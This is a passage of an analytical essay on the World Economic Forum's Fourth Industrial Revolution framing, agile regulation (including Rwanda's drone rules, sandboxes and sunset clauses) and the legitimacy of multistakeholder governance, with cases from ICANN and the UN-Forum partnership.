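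When Ramaphosa appointed the commissioners, the independent analyst Charley Lewis warned that they would need resources and "teeth" to avoid the fate of earlier bodies, as Mzekandaba reported in *Government pins hopes on 4IR commission* (2019). They had little of either. They were to meet twice a year and could only make recommendations. By June 2022 the government had implemented none of these, according to Steyn in *SA lags several African countries on AI policy* (2022). The government launched an AI institute that November. The commission seems to have lapsed without a formal end.

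At a parliamentary webinar in February 2025, a senior official in the science department said that South Africa had "no choice but to embrace" the Fourth Industrial Revolution and could not control the pace of new technology. The webinar ended with a call for the government to draft substantive AI legislation, so the participants evidently thought that the law could govern AI even if nobody could stop it.

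By late 2026 Ramaphosa was using the term "AI" instead of "Fourth Industrial Revolution". On 20 November, after five days in Silicon Valley, he gave his government 90 days to write a national AI action plan, according to SAnews' *President gives government 90 days to develop national AI action plan* (2026). The plan is to cover better public services and investment in AI infrastructure, which the commission had also wanted.

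The defenders are therefore right about attention, since the phrase brought technology to the attention of presidents in South Korea and South Africa. Their case is much weaker on investment and training. The phrase also made it easy to relabel existing work. In August 2018, a South African trade official speaking at the twentieth anniversary of an existing productivity scheme promised support for companies taking part in the revolution, as SAnews reported in *Dti lends support to companies in 4th industrial revolution* (2018).

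### The same frame for industrial strategy

The South African commissioners compared seven national strategies, which they grouped under the Fourth Industrial Revolution although few of those governments had used the phrase as a title:

| Country | Strategy | Main aim, as the commissioners saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Industrie 4.0 | Decentralised digital manufacturing |
| India | #AI4ALL | Technological leadership for inclusive growth |
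| Japan | Society 5.0 | Solving social problems with new technology |
| Malaysia | Industry4WRD | Digital transformation of manufacturing |
| Singapore | Smart Nation | Digitising daily life, especially public services |
| United Arab Emirates | Fourth industrial strategy | Becoming the world's hub and laboratory for the new technologies |
| United Kingdom | Industrial Strategy | Global business leadership through AI |

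A government chose the goals in all of them. Companies took part in many, often through jointly funded experiments, but the commissioners concluded that the state was central. This is a familiar kind of industrial strategy, in which a government picks industries or technologies to support in the hope of beating other countries.

Even where the state leads, critics worry about whose interests the phrase serves. The sociologist Simon Schaupp argues that Germany's official vision of Industrie 4.0 rallied people behind national competitiveness and depicted an industry without labour conflicts, which limited debate about other digital futures. *Repudiating the Fourth Industrial Revolution Discourse* analyses strategies by governments and international bodies and likewise finds that they lean towards business. A ministry can lead a strategy and still write it mainly for exporters. The evidence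 better fits a modest version of Moll's charge, that the frame pushes governments to pursue growth and competitiveness, than the view that the frame weakens the state.

Schwab argues that because the new technologies are so broad in their effects, governments should govern them jointly with business and civil society. Shin starts from nearly the same premise, that almost no problem in this revolution falls to a single ministry, but concludes that the president needs a stronger committee with ministers on it. Both conclusions are compatible with everything Schwab says about speed, breadth and fusion. To justify multistakeholder governance, Schwab also needs a premise about who has the right to decide, and that premise doesn't follow from the existence of a fourth industrial revolution.

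## Agile governance and the claim that law is too slow

Schwab most often cites speed as the reason for changing how governments make rules. In *Foreign Affairs*, he wrote that the "top down" approach "is no longer feasible", because most legislators and regulators cannot cope with the pace of change. Two years later he drew a comparison with climate change in the World Economic Forum's *Fourth Industrial Revolution Book Calls for Urgent Upgrade* (2018), a press release for his second book on the subject. He said the world took more than a decade to agree on a collective response to climate change, and that if it took as long over the new technologies, it would lose the chance to influence them.

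### Two ideas in one definition

The Forum's remedy is agile governance, which its 2018 white paper *Agile Governance* defines as policymaking that is "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable" and that "acknowledges that policy development is no longer limited to governments". Mergenthale, Landale and Guthrie, in *From Reactive Policy to Agile Governance*, quote another sentence of the definition, which adds a "continual readiness to rapidly navigate change".

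Like the last step of Schwab's argument, the definition combines two demands, that governments revise rules often and that people outside government help make them. Forum writers usually present the two together. The World Economic Forum's *The urgency of shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018), for example, says governments must find new ways to "create and update rules over time in collaboration with other sectors".

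Frequent revision of rules and company participation in making them can exist separately. British income tax lapses every year unless Parliament renews it, so MPs revisit the rates annually, and no company has a vote. At the International Labour Organization, employers' and workers' delegates have voted alongside governments since 1919. Its first convention, adopted that year, limits industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 hours a week and is still in force.

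The Forum's definition of "agile" includes a factual claim, that governments no longer make policy alone, so anyone who accepts the definition also accepts the claim. The Forum also says that companies and civil society organisations, like governments, are "struggling to keep up". If all three are behind, slowness is not a reason to prefer one of them over the others to write the rules.

The word "agile" comes from software, where a group of programmers published a manifesto in 2001 for a way of working in which a team releases a rough version early, learns from its users and improves it in short cycles. In 2015 a Forum council on software, which had also run the tipping-point survey, adapted the manifesto for governments. Mergenthale and colleagues list its four preferences: outcomes over rules, responding to change over following a plan, participation over control, and self-organisation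 over centralisation.

The analogy with agile software development works well for revising rules over time but badly for deciding who should write them. Regulators can learn from a first version, although they can't undo an injury as easily as a programmer can withdraw a faulty release. Agile programmers wanted to collaborate with the customer, who would use the product. The people who live with the results of a safety rule are mostly members of the public, while the organisations with the time and motive to help draft it are mostly the companies it will bind.

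### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal scholars call the gap between changing technology and the law that governs it the pacing problem. Its size depends on how fast the technology changes and how long a rule takes to write. If a price falls by a factor of *g* each year, it falls by a factor of *g* to the power *T* while a regulator spends *T* years writing a rule. Electricity became about 4.6% cheaper a year in the century when its price fell fastest, which amounts to a 13% drop over three years. The price of AI that achieves a given test score has been falling 13-fold a year. If that pace held, the price would fall about 2,200-fold (13³) during a three-year rulemaking, but less than twofold if the regulator could revise the rule in three months.

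Such a gap matters only when the rule depends on what is changing. A law that defined a powerful AI model by the cost of building it would quickly go out of date. The law requiring drivers to stop for a school bus applied to Waymo's software from its first day on the road, and cheaper computing will not make it obsolete.

The British scholar David Collingridge described a deeper difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology early in its life, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol was one of his cases. Oil companies began selling it in the 1920s, and by the time governments accepted the evidence of harm, refineries and engines depended on it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

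Collingridge's dilemma is a problem of knowledge and cost, so it would trouble governments even if technology moved slowly. The Forum's *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020), a toolkit for regulators written with the British government, restates the dilemma without naming Collingridge. It warns that regulators who act too soon may stifle an innovation they don't understand, and those who act too late may miss the risks. The Forum advises them to steer a young technology with guidance, codes of practice and voluntary standards, and to write binding rules once it has matured.

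Agile governance is a reasonable answer to early ignorance, but it does less about entrenchment, because people come to depend on a technology as it matures. Collingridge instead wanted societies to prefer technologies that they could still change or abandon cheaply after discovering a mistake. The Forum wants the rules to stay flexible but says much less about keeping the technology flexible. Even if a regulator can rewrite a rule every month, those who depend on the technology may be unable to afford the changes needed to comply.

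### How the techniques work

The toolkit's slogan is that "regulate-and-forget" should give way to "adapt-and-learn". It sets out seven approaches but states that it isn't a guide to good practice, because in many cases there is too little evidence to recommend a technique definitively.

In anticipatory regulation, officials research which products are likely to arrive within a set period, estimate each one's value to the economy and society, and assess whether it needs new rules. They check the list with innovators, academics and civil society, rank the items, and decide whether to act at all. They can also write scenarios and test a policy against each one, as British government scientists did with four versions of transport in 2040. The weak point is the initial list, which can omit products, as the Forum's 2015 survey omitted chatbots.

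Outcome-based rules state the result a company must achieve and let it choose the method. A prescriptive rule might require a certain type of brake, for instance, while an outcome-based rule would set a maximum stopping distance and so would still apply when someone invented a better brake. But companies have to work out what will satisfy the regulator, which is hard for small firms, and the regulator has to judge many different solutions. The Forum therefore recommends publishing guidance alongside the goals, and concedes that detailed rules may be better where conditions are stable.

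Where legislators want detailed rules, they can add clauses that prompt a later review. An experimentation clause lets officials suspend a requirement for a trial. Under Italy's "right to innovate", introduced in 2020, a company or university that runs into a legal obstacle can ask for a temporary exemption, and if the trial succeeds, the ministry considers changing the rule for everyone. A sunset clause makes a rule expire unless legislators renew it, as happens with British income tax. To argue for such clauses, the Forum cites Deloitte's finding that 67% of the sections in the US Code of Federal Regulations had never changed since they were written. This is a sign of neglect only if those sections needed changing, and many rules can stand for decades without doing harm.

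A regulatory sandbox tests a product and a rule together. The regulator first finds out whether companies face a real legal barrier, then invites applications and chooses among them by published criteria. It agrees on safeguards with each company, lets the trial run for a fixed time while the company shares its data, and uses the results to revise the rule for the whole industry. San Francisco ran something similar for electric scooters. Twelve companies applied, and the city gave permits to two, capping the number of scooters at 625 for six months and later at 2,500. It wrote what it learned about parking and complaints into the permits of the four companies it admitted afterwards.

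The best study of what sandboxes achieve is about finance. Britain's financial regulator opened the first one in 2016, and economists at the Bank for International Settlements compared the firms that entered with firms that did not. Entrants went on to raise 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by half. The economists attribute this to investors knowing more about the firms and worrying less about the law. Regulators choose the most promising applicants, which may explain some of the difference, although the economists tried to allow for that. The study covers only the effects on companies, not whether customers were safer or the rules improved, which are the Forum's reasons for calling sandboxes a way to learn.

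Data-driven supervision comes in two forms. Regulators can publish a rule as computer code as well as prose, so that companies' systems can apply it automatically. New Zealand tried this by putting legal drafters and programmers in one team, and found that it made the logic of the rules clearer. Regulators can also use data to predict which firms are most likely to break the rules and inspect those first. The Forum acknowledges a tension in the first approach, because code suits the exact, prescriptive rules that outcome-based regulation tries to replace. It also warns that poor data can lead regulators to target the wrong firms.

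Co-regulation gives industry part of the job of regulating. The Forum describes arrangements ranging from schemes that companies run with very little help from the state to schemes that carry out a duty set by statute. It argues that companies know more about their products than regulators do and can write rules faster. But it also says these schemes need monitoring, and sometimes a credible threat of legislation. Without checks, it says, companies may rush through changes or leave rules unchanged to keep competitors out.

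One of its examples is the code of conduct that Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Microsoft agreed with the European Commission in 2016, which committed them to reviewing most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. The share they reviewed within that time reached 90% in 2020 but fell to 64% by 2022. That year the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, which puts binding duties on large platforms, and in 2025 it brought a revised version of the code under the Act.

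The other two approaches are coordination among a country's regulators and cooperation between countries. Co-regulation is the only one of the seven in which companies write the rules. In the others, companies supply information and proposals, and a public authority decides. Most of the toolkit is therefore about learning and revising rules, and a government could adopt nearly all of it without accepting that policy is no longer the business of governments.

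### Rwanda's drone rules

The Forum's favourite example of agile governance is Rwanda. The country is mountainous, and in the rainy season lorries struggle to get blood to rural hospitals in time for women who bleed heavily during childbirth. In 2015 the government began talks with Zipline, a Californian company whose small drones drop packages by parachute.

Rwanda's first drone regulations, published that year, were prescriptive and did not suit long automated flights. The government worked around them by treating Zipline's drones as state aircraft for emergency deliveries, and the civil aviation authority approved each operation in real time. According to the World Economic Forum's *Advanced Drone Operations Toolkit* (2018), getting from the concept to the first flights took about 18 months. Zipline had to show inspectors that its drones could hold an assigned altitude and could circle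 for an hour and still deliver usable blood. It also argued that Rwanda's skies had so little traffic that a collision was very unlikely even if the drones could not detect other aircraft. Deliveries began in October 2016.

The Forum arrived after this. It became Rwanda's partner in 2017, when the government was already writing new drone rules, as Cheney (2018), in *Rwanda could become a model for drone regulation*, reported from Davos. Rwanda sent an official to work at the Forum's centre in San Francisco. A taskforce from the aviation authority, the technology ministry and the Forum's drone team met every week to draft the regulations, which the cabinet approved in January 2018. The main changes appear in The EastAfrican's *Rwanda skies now open for commercial drone flyers* (2018):

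| Subject | Rules of 2015 | Rules of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights beyond the operator's sight | Not provided for | Possible with approval |
| Highly automated drones | Not provided for | Possible with approval |
| Liability insurance | At least $1 million | Fixed minimum dropped |
| Night flights | Not permitted | Case by case, for commercial operators |

Operators had been evading the insurance requirement, which was unworkable. That is a good argument for revising rules after seeing how people respond to them.

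The new approach was "performance-based", the aviation industry's term for outcome-based. Operators described who would fly, where, for what purpose and with what equipment, and had to show that the risk was acceptable. They no longer had to fly a certified type of machine. If the risk was too high, the authority could ask for backup systems, more training, proof of reliability or another pilot. Officials used the specific operations risk assessment, which grades the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft and requires stronger safeguards as the danger rises. An international group of aviation regulators had developed it, largely from Swiss practice.

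Rwanda supervised drones closely even though its methods were flexible. According to the Rwanda Civil Aviation Authority's *Unmanned Operator Certificate* page, applicants must submit a concept of operation and a risk assessment, and certificate holders must report any accident within 24 hours. allAfrica's *Rwanda*, an article on why the country regulates drones tightly, gives the penalty for flying without authorisation as three to five years in prison. The rules also rest on an ordinary statute, the civil aviation law of April 2018, which Mutabaruka (2018) cited as their legal backing in *Rwanda's UAS Regulations*, a presentation to other aviation officials.

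The companies' role in drafting the rules is less clear than the Forum's language of co-design suggests. Zipline had worked closely with the authority for about a year before its first flights, so its experience probably shaped the rules. But the authority held its meeting to consult companies on the new regulations after the cabinet had approved them. Fifteen organisations attended: four international drone operators, two Rwandan companies, four academic institutions and five ministries.

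The rules at first slowed Zipline down. The company was about to expand from 21 delivery points to 473, and each new route needed its own risk assessment. Its chief operating officer, Will Hetzler, expected the nearly 500 reviews to take five years. Charis, a Rwandan operator, did better. By November 2018, it had made more than 1,200 flights that year and mapped over 20,000 hectares, and its founder said the rules had pushed it to improve its safety and skills. But a young company might have grown quickly without the rules, and the Forum offers no comparison with operators elsewhere.

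Zipline eventually expanded to serve more than 400 hospitals and clinics and to deliver three-quarters of the blood supply outside Rwanda's capital, according to FreightWaves' *Rwanda launches nationwide drone delivery service with Zipline*. In February 2026 Rwanda agreed to extend the service to the whole country and start urban deliveries, supported by an award to Zipline of up to $150 million from the American State Department (Zipline, 2026). The World Economic Forum's *Revamping drone regulations for innovation and safety* reports that Tanzania used the Rwandan rules as one of its models and that the Forum was working with 11 other countries.

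The case is good evidence for outcome-based rules and for revising them in light of experience, but weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. Rwanda replaced its rules once in three years, which is sensible but hardly continuous revision. The life-saving service began under a special exemption, before the Forum was involved, and the former technology minister credited the president's office with getting things done on time. An official at UNICEF, the UN children's agency, told Cheney that governments in many of the countries where it works have fewer restrictions and are more willing to work with partners. A regulator with hundreds of airliners in its airspace would have found Zipline's safety case much harder to accept.

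### Governments that adopted the idea

Britain went furthest in adopting the Forum's vocabulary. In June 2019 its business department published a white paper called *Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, which promised more outcome-based rules, more testing and earlier advice to innovators. It also created a Regulatory Horizons Council to tell ministers which technologies needed new rules. A £10 million fund was already paying for 15 projects run by regulators, on subjects from AI medical devices to smart shipping.

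The council's best result was on nuclear fusion. In 2021 it advised ministers to leave fusion plants with the ordinary environmental and safety regulators, because the plants are less dangerous than existing nuclear power stations. Parliament put this into law in 2023, before anyone had built a commercial fusion plant. In October 2024 a new government moved the council's work into a Regulatory Innovation Office.

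Japan's economy ministry published three reports between 2020 and 2022 that turned agile governance into a cycle. Government and companies analyse the risks, set goals, design systems to meet them, run the systems and evaluate the results, then revise both the goals and the systems. Companies design much of their own compliance and must explain it to the public. This gives them a larger role than most of the Forum's toolkit does.

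Japan also looked for outdated law by reviewing about 10,000 provisions that required paper, visual inspection or someone's physical presence. Parliament amended many of them through a single law in 2023. Some rules still told companies to submit data on floppy disks. This supports Schwab's complaint that law lags behind technology, but floppy disks had been obsolete for many years, so the rules were out of date because nobody had reviewed them.

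Britain, Canada, Denmark, Italy, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates founded Agile Nations in late 2020. Their regulators agreed to cooperate on work ranging from foresight to enforcement. The network cannot change any member's law, so its value depends on what national regulators do with it. In 2021 the OECD adopted a recommendation on agile regulation, which is also non-binding. In September 2025 the Forum and the Emirati government launched the Global Regulatory Innovation Platform to help governments modernise their rules for new technology.

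### Is law really too slow?

Schwab's climate comparison illustrates the most serious objection, which is that political disagreement can delay law even when the problem isn't changing too fast for governments. They signed a framework treaty on climate in 1992 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, and in between they argued about who should cut emissions and who should pay. Privacy law is a clearer test, because the EU and the United States faced the same technology. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, when Congress had been debating a comparable law for almost two decades without passing one. Cities can also act quickly. Companies put scooters on San Francisco's pavements in March 2018 without asking, and the city passed its permit law the following month.

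Defenders of agile governance can reply that even when the delay is political, a technology may become entrenched while legislators argue. A strong recent example is ChatGPT, which appeared while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, so lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. But this is a reason to give regulators standing powers, so that they don't have to wait for a legislature. Companies that stand to lose from a law often contribute to political delay, and it is not obvious that giving them a larger role would shorten it.

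Legislators have long known how to create such powers. In 1990 the British Parliament barred growing human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days and created an authority to license clinics and research. In 2008 it gave ministers the power to permit a treatment, then still experimental, that uses a donor's egg to prevent inherited mitochondrial disease. Ministers could therefore permit a technique that did not exist in 1990, while Parliament kept control of the moral questions. Parliament approved the detailed regulations in 2015, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight babies. Delegation has limits, however. American courts, for instance, stopped deferring in 2024 to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so an agency that stretches an old law to fit a new technology is now more likely to lose in court.

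Legislatures can act quickly in an emergency. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Act on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. The Forum also uses the pandemic as evidence that governments can speed up, citing telemedicine and drone delivery. But legislating this quickly reduces scrutiny. Prosecutors who reviewed the first 44 charges under the Coronavirus Act found that every one was wrong. In *How governance is changing in the 4IR*, Elmi and Davis want governments to share responsibility, but they think it partly unfair to treat governments as chronically ill-prepared, since some of their complexity comes from having to represent and protect whole populations.

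Frequent revision also burdens small organisations more than large ones. Suppose that a proper response to a draft rule takes one person two weeks. A small charity can easily manage this once in ten years, but if officials revise the rule every quarter, the charity needs someone for eight weeks a year on that rule alone. A large company already employs a department for such work. After a few rounds, officials may be hearing mainly from the industry. The Forum recognises this danger and tells regulators to seek out under-represented views, but its examples are start-ups and small businesses.

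Old rules can also favour the powerful. Established companies have usually adapted to them and may defend them because they keep newcomers out, so leaving a bad rule in place does not protect the charity. Regulators can reduce the burden by revising rules on a fixed timetable, publishing the data behind each change and paying for public-interest groups to take part. They can also separate the staff who run sandboxes from the staff who enforce the law, as the Forum recommends.

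## Who decides in multistakeholder governance, and by what right

Agile governance does not settle whether companies should share in making decisions. The Forum calls this sharing "multistakeholder" governance, but people also use "multistakeholder" to describe a discussion in Davos, the body that coordinates domain names and a fund that pays for malaria drugs.

### What separates it from consultation and lobbying

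Scholte (2020), in *Multistakeholderism*, describes this way of governing as a major alternative, and sometimes a challenge, to rule-making among states. Several older practices resemble it. Four questions help to tell them apart: who chooses the participants, who holds a vote or veto, whom the result binds, and who can remove the people who decide. The usual answers are these:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the participants | Who holds a vote or veto | Whom the result binds | Who can remove the deciders |
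|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | Anyone may reply, or officials invite people | Officials | Everyone the law covers | Ministers or voters |
| Lobbying | Lobbyists choose themselves | Officials | Everyone the law covers | Ministers or voters |
| Self-regulation | The industry | Member companies | Companies that join | Member companies |
| Public-private partnership | A government and its contractor | Both, within the contract | The two parties | Each side, for its own managers |
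| Multilateral governance | Each state names its delegates | States | States that sign and ratify | Each government, for its own delegates |
| Multistakeholder governance | A convener, or each group for itself | At least two kinds of participant | Usually those who agree to it | Depends on the body |

A ministry that consults the public on a draft law remains free to ignore every reply. Lobbying works in much the same way, except that the lobbyist approaches the government, often in private. In self-regulation, an industry writes its own rules, as Hollywood's trade association has done with film ratings since 1968. A public-private partnership usually delivers something, such as a toll road that a company builds and runs, while the government continues to make the traffic laws.

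Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, argues that simply labelling a process multistakeholder or not is too crude, and that organisers have applied the label to processes that aren't particularly open. He proposes judging each process on several separate criteria.

### Twenty-two types

In *Multistakeholderism*, Raymond and DeNardis (2015) define multistakeholder governance as at least two classes of actor jointly managing something they regard as a public matter, and sharing authority under procedural rules that establish who may do what.

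The classes of participant are states, intergovernmental organisations such as the UN, companies, and civil society. They can form six pairs, four groups of three and one group of four, or 11 combinations in all. In each combination, participants may have similar formal powers, as voters do in an election, or different ones, as a legislature and a court do, which gives 22 types.

Raymond and DeNardis exclude pure hierarchy, because someone who can only obey isn't taking part in governing. They also exclude arrangements with no authority at all, since a common enterprise needs some rules that everyone accepts. Multilateral governance falls outside the scheme because it has only one class of actor, states, which are formally equal. Their examples show how much the types differ:

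| Body | Task | Participants | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN | Coordinating domain names | All four classes | Different powers |
| Internet Engineering Task Force | Writing technical standards | Individuals, mostly from companies, some from governments and civil society | Similar powers |
| International Organization of Securities Commissions | Setting standards for financial markets | Regulators, intergovernmental bodies, industry associations | Mostly different powers |
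| UN Global Compact | Promoting voluntary principles for companies | All four classes | Different roles |
| Roundtable on Sustainable Biomaterials | Setting standards for biofuels and similar products | All four classes | Fairly similar powers |
| ITU | Making telecommunications treaties and standards | States, with companies and universities as paying members | States decide, so it doesn't qualify |

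This definition is broader than the Forum's. It would include a body of companies and campaigners with no government members, while Schwab wants governments to take part. The definition also sets no standard of quality. It requires rules for sharing authority but doesn't require them to be fair, and it counts the classes present whether or not their members are independent of one another.

In 2005 a UN working group described internet governance as the work of governments, the private sector and civil society "in their respective roles", but avoided the question of power by not settling what those roles were. Raymond and DeNardis point out that most of the group's 40 members were senior government officials, and that the organisations running the internet had no representatives. They argue that the working group was hardly multistakeholder itself.

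### From the company's stakeholders to the world's

Schwab's version of multistakeholder governance began as advice to managers. The Japan Times (2020) quotes a 2013 interview in which he summed up the message of his 1971 book, that "problems should always be solved through dialogues among the stakeholders".

At the 1973 meeting in Davos, participants signed a code of ethics, which the Forum reprinted as the World Economic Forum's *Davos Manifesto 1973* (2019). It sets out what managers owe to four groups:

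- Clients should get the best value.
- Investors should earn more than they would on government bonds.
- Employees should have continuity of work, rising real income and a more humane workplace.
- Society should benefit from careful use of resources, from the company's knowledge and from "appropriate taxes".

Managers must "harmonize the different interests", and they need profit in order to serve any of the groups.

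The code is a decent ethic for an executive, and it was a real alternative to the view that a company should serve only its shareholders. But managers do all the harmonizing of competing interests, while employees and clients receive good treatment without getting a vote. The code also has no rule for cases where higher wages would mean a lower return, so managers must settle those too.

For the Forum's fiftieth anniversary, Schwab's *Davos Manifesto 2020* restated the purpose of a company as engaging "all its stakeholders in shared and sustained value creation", and added suppliers and local communities to the stakeholders named in 1973, which already included society. The new manifesto also describes a multinational company as a stakeholder in the world's future, alongside governments and civil society.

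The older idea of stakeholder capitalism doesn't justify multistakeholder governance, and someone can admire it while rejecting multistakeholder governance. A factory owner should consider the town's interests, but that duty doesn't entitle the owner to a seat on the town council.

The Forum had moved into public affairs ten years earlier. In 2009, after the financial crisis, it began the Global Redesign Initiative, led by Schwab, his colleague Richard Samans and Mark Malloch-Brown, a former deputy secretary-general of the UN. Over 18 months, 40 expert councils drafted proposals on particular subjects. The Forum published the result as *Everybody's Business* (2010), which called for international institutions to become "more proactive and strategic, more inclusive".

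Its best-known critic is Harris Gleckman, a sociologist who once worked at the UN's centre on transnational corporations. His *Multi-Stakeholder Governance* (2016) quotes the first step of the Forum's plan, which was to treat intergovernmental institutions as "a core, but not the sole and sometimes not the most crucial, component" of global cooperation. Under the plan, companies, countries, charities, universities and parts of the UN that agreed on a problem could start work on it together without waiting for all governments. Governments could then defer to the group, recognise it in practice or later give it a legal basis.

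Gleckman finds it ingenious and disturbing that the plan needed no government's approval. He is right that this let the Forum go ahead without a public debate. But the Forum can't impose the plan on anyone. Its influence depends on whether others treat its work as settled, and citizens can blame their governments for choosing to do so.

He also sees the company's supremacy in a diagram from Schwab's early work, which puts the firm in the centre and "government and society" together in one of the ovals around it. That reading is a little unfair, because the diagram explains how to run a company. The expert councils are better evidence. By 2014 the number of councils had grown from 40 to 69, with another 17 regional and coordinating councils. The Forum's staff chose the members, and the councils did not publish their agendas.

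### ICANN's procedures

In internet governance, by contrast, the contracts came before the theory of stakeholders. According to the Internet Governance Project's *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (2024), the people who set up ICANN in 1998 never said "multistakeholder" but often said "privatization". The Clinton administration wanted the industry and its users to govern domain names through private contracts, without a treaty or a regulator.

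ICANN has since acquired the detailed procedures that the Forum's councils lacked. A nominating committee drawn from ICANN's various groups chooses eight of the 16 voting directors. The bodies responsible for addresses, country domains such as .uk and general domains such as .com choose two each, a committee of ordinary users chooses one, and the chief executive holds the last seat. Government officials cannot be directors. When the governments' committee gives formal advice, the board must either follow it or explain in writing why it won't.

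The United States ended its contract with ICANN in 2016, and the organisation changed its bylaws to replace American oversight. The board now needs a 60% vote to reject consensus advice from governments. The groups that make up the organisation can also jointly remove a director or the entire board.

The dispute over .amazon tested these arrangements. Amazon, the American retailer, applied for the domain in 2012, and Brazil and Peru objected that the name belonged to a region and its people. The governments' committee advised against the application, and ICANN's board rejected it in 2014. Amazon then went to an independent review panel, which found in 2017 that the board had deferred to the governments without judging their reasons for itself. ICANN approved the domain in 2019, after talks between the company and the Amazonian countries failed. Many South Americans resented the result, with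 some justification, but both sides knew who would decide and where they could appeal.

ICANN's contracts have force because the internet's addressing system relies on a single master list of top-level domains, and nobody can run a top-level domain without signing. Hardly any other policy problem involves such a list. Raymond and DeNardis find that even much of internet governance is closer to industry self-regulation. For example, network operators connect with each other through private agreements, and social media companies write their users' privacy terms. The Forum's supporters are therefore relying on a small and unusual part of the internet when they cite it as proof that multistakeholder governance works.

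### The case for it

Defenders start with Schwab's point that no single group knows enough to steer a new technology. Affected communities, as well as companies, have knowledge that governments lack. On the board of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, for example, delegates from communities living with the diseases vote alongside donor governments. They know things a finance ministry does not, such as why patients stop collecting their medicine.

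Multistakeholder bodies can also work across borders when governments cannot agree. Governments failed to agree on a forest treaty at the Rio summit in 1992, and the following year campaigners and timber businesses founded the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from well-managed forests. Gleckman concedes that the council changed a significant part of the world timber market. A multinational company that adopts a standard can apply it in dozens of countries without waiting for their parliaments to act.

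The remaining argument is about consent. People are more likely to follow rules they helped write, and many think it unfair to leave them out. *Norm dynamics in a post-hegemonic world*, by Taggart and Abraham, describes a global norm, with limited reach so far, that everyone who affects a public problem or suffers its effects should help address it. These two groups have different claims to take part. If a chemical plant pollutes a river, its owner has a claim because the clean-up needs the owner's cooperation, and the villagers who have to drink from the river downstream have one because of what they stand to lose.

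Companies' knowledge justifies consulting them but is a poor reason to give them a vote, just as courts rely on expert witnesses without putting them on the jury. The argument about borders is stronger, though easy to overstate, because a government can regulate any foreign company that wants to sell in its market. Consent matters most where no authority can compel anyone. The founders of the Forest Stewardship Council, for example, were not displacing a treaty, because none existed. The case for relying on consent is much weaker when companies propose a joint body instead of action a legislature could take.

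### Who gets a seat

Gleckman objects to multistakeholder groups that take over a problem, but not to companies that advise governments or argue for a position. He begins with how the groups choose their members. Every government names its own delegates to a treaty conference, whereas the sponsor of a multistakeholder group usually decides which kinds of participant to include and then picks individuals to represent them. He says sponsors tend to leave out anyone who is uncooperative and anyone the likely outcome would harm.

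States also exclude people from decisions. South Africa's president, without needing a corporate sponsor, appointed far more business people than trade unionists to his commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Many of the governments at a treaty conference have never won a free election, so their delegates represent rulers rather than citizens. Gleckman himself notes that the most powerful states gave themselves special seats on the UN Security Council. CircleID's *Multistakeholderism and Its Discontents*, which defends the multistakeholder model against critics, concedes that there are real questions about accountability but points out that Russia and China openly oppose internet governance led by non-state bodies.

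The objection that many governments are themselves undemocratic is a strong reply to anyone who thinks multilateral rule-making is democratic by nature. A dissident can join an ICANN working group even though her government would never include her in its delegation. The objection is a weaker argument for including companies, because a government's lack of a democratic mandate doesn't give one to corporate executives. It supports adding people whom governments silence, and the Forum, which is funded mainly by companies' fees, isn't an obvious place to find them.

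### Who defines the problem

The members of a group also define the problem it addresses. Governments can spend weeks negotiating a phrase because the wording often limits the remedy. Gleckman fears that a group led by companies will define an issue so that a market solution looks best. In a case study that accompanies his essay, the food rights campaigner Flavio Valente argues that this happened with nutrition policy. He says richer countries weakened the UN's nutrition committee while promoting Scaling Up Nutrition, an initiative with 123 member businesses. In his account, such corporate influence favours pills, powders and fortified foods over small farmers' control of what they grow.

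Fortified food can be a very good remedy, as iodised salt has been for goitre, so a company's interest in selling a solution doesn't make the solution bad. Valente's complaint is still reasonable, because someone without a product to sell might have started with land or wages. Publishing a draft definition of the problem for comment before choosing members would address much of the complaint with little effort.

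### Accountability and the UN partnership

Diplomats answer to their governments for what they agree, and those governments may need parliament's approval and money from the budget to carry it out. Gleckman observes that members of multistakeholder groups have no comparable duty to commit resources, consult those they claim to represent or accept liability. They can also leave when they like. Governments break promises too, and ICANN shows that a private body can write rules on appeals and removal. Accountability depends on such rules, though, and Gleckman complains that most groups keep their procedures vague and confidential.

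The argument became public in June 2019, when the UN and the Forum signed a partnership to speed up work on the UN's 2030 development goals. The partnership covers finance, climate change, health, gender equality, education and "digital cooperation", which includes setting standards for digital governance that suit the Fourth Industrial Revolution. UN secretary-general António Guterres said the agreement pointed the way to shared prosperity and was rooted in UN norms, according to the World Economic Forum (2019). In openDemocracy's *How the United Nations is quietly being turned into a public-private partnership*, Gleckman complained that the Forum displayed the agreement on its website while the UN's site showed little more than a picture of the pen used to sign it.

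Campaigners wrote to Guterres asking him to end the UN's deal with the Forum. WECF's *Hundreds of civil society organisations worldwide denounce World Economic Forum's takeover* reported that 240 organisations and 40 international networks had signed the letter, and the Transnational Institute later put the number at more than 400. The signatories argued that corporate leaders would become "whisper advisors" to the heads of UN departments, and that companies from industries such as oil, arms and pharmaceuticals would gain influence over efforts to regulate them. They saw the deal as a step towards replacing multilateral governance.

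The text itself is much milder than that. *The United Nations-World Economic Forum Strategic Partnership Framework for the 2030 Agenda* is four pages long and not legally binding, and each side pays its own costs. The practical commitments are mostly invitations, including one for the secretary-general to give a keynote speech at Davos, along with joint publicity and a yearly review by the leaders of both organisations. No company gets a vote or a veto, so by the four questions this is not multistakeholder governance.

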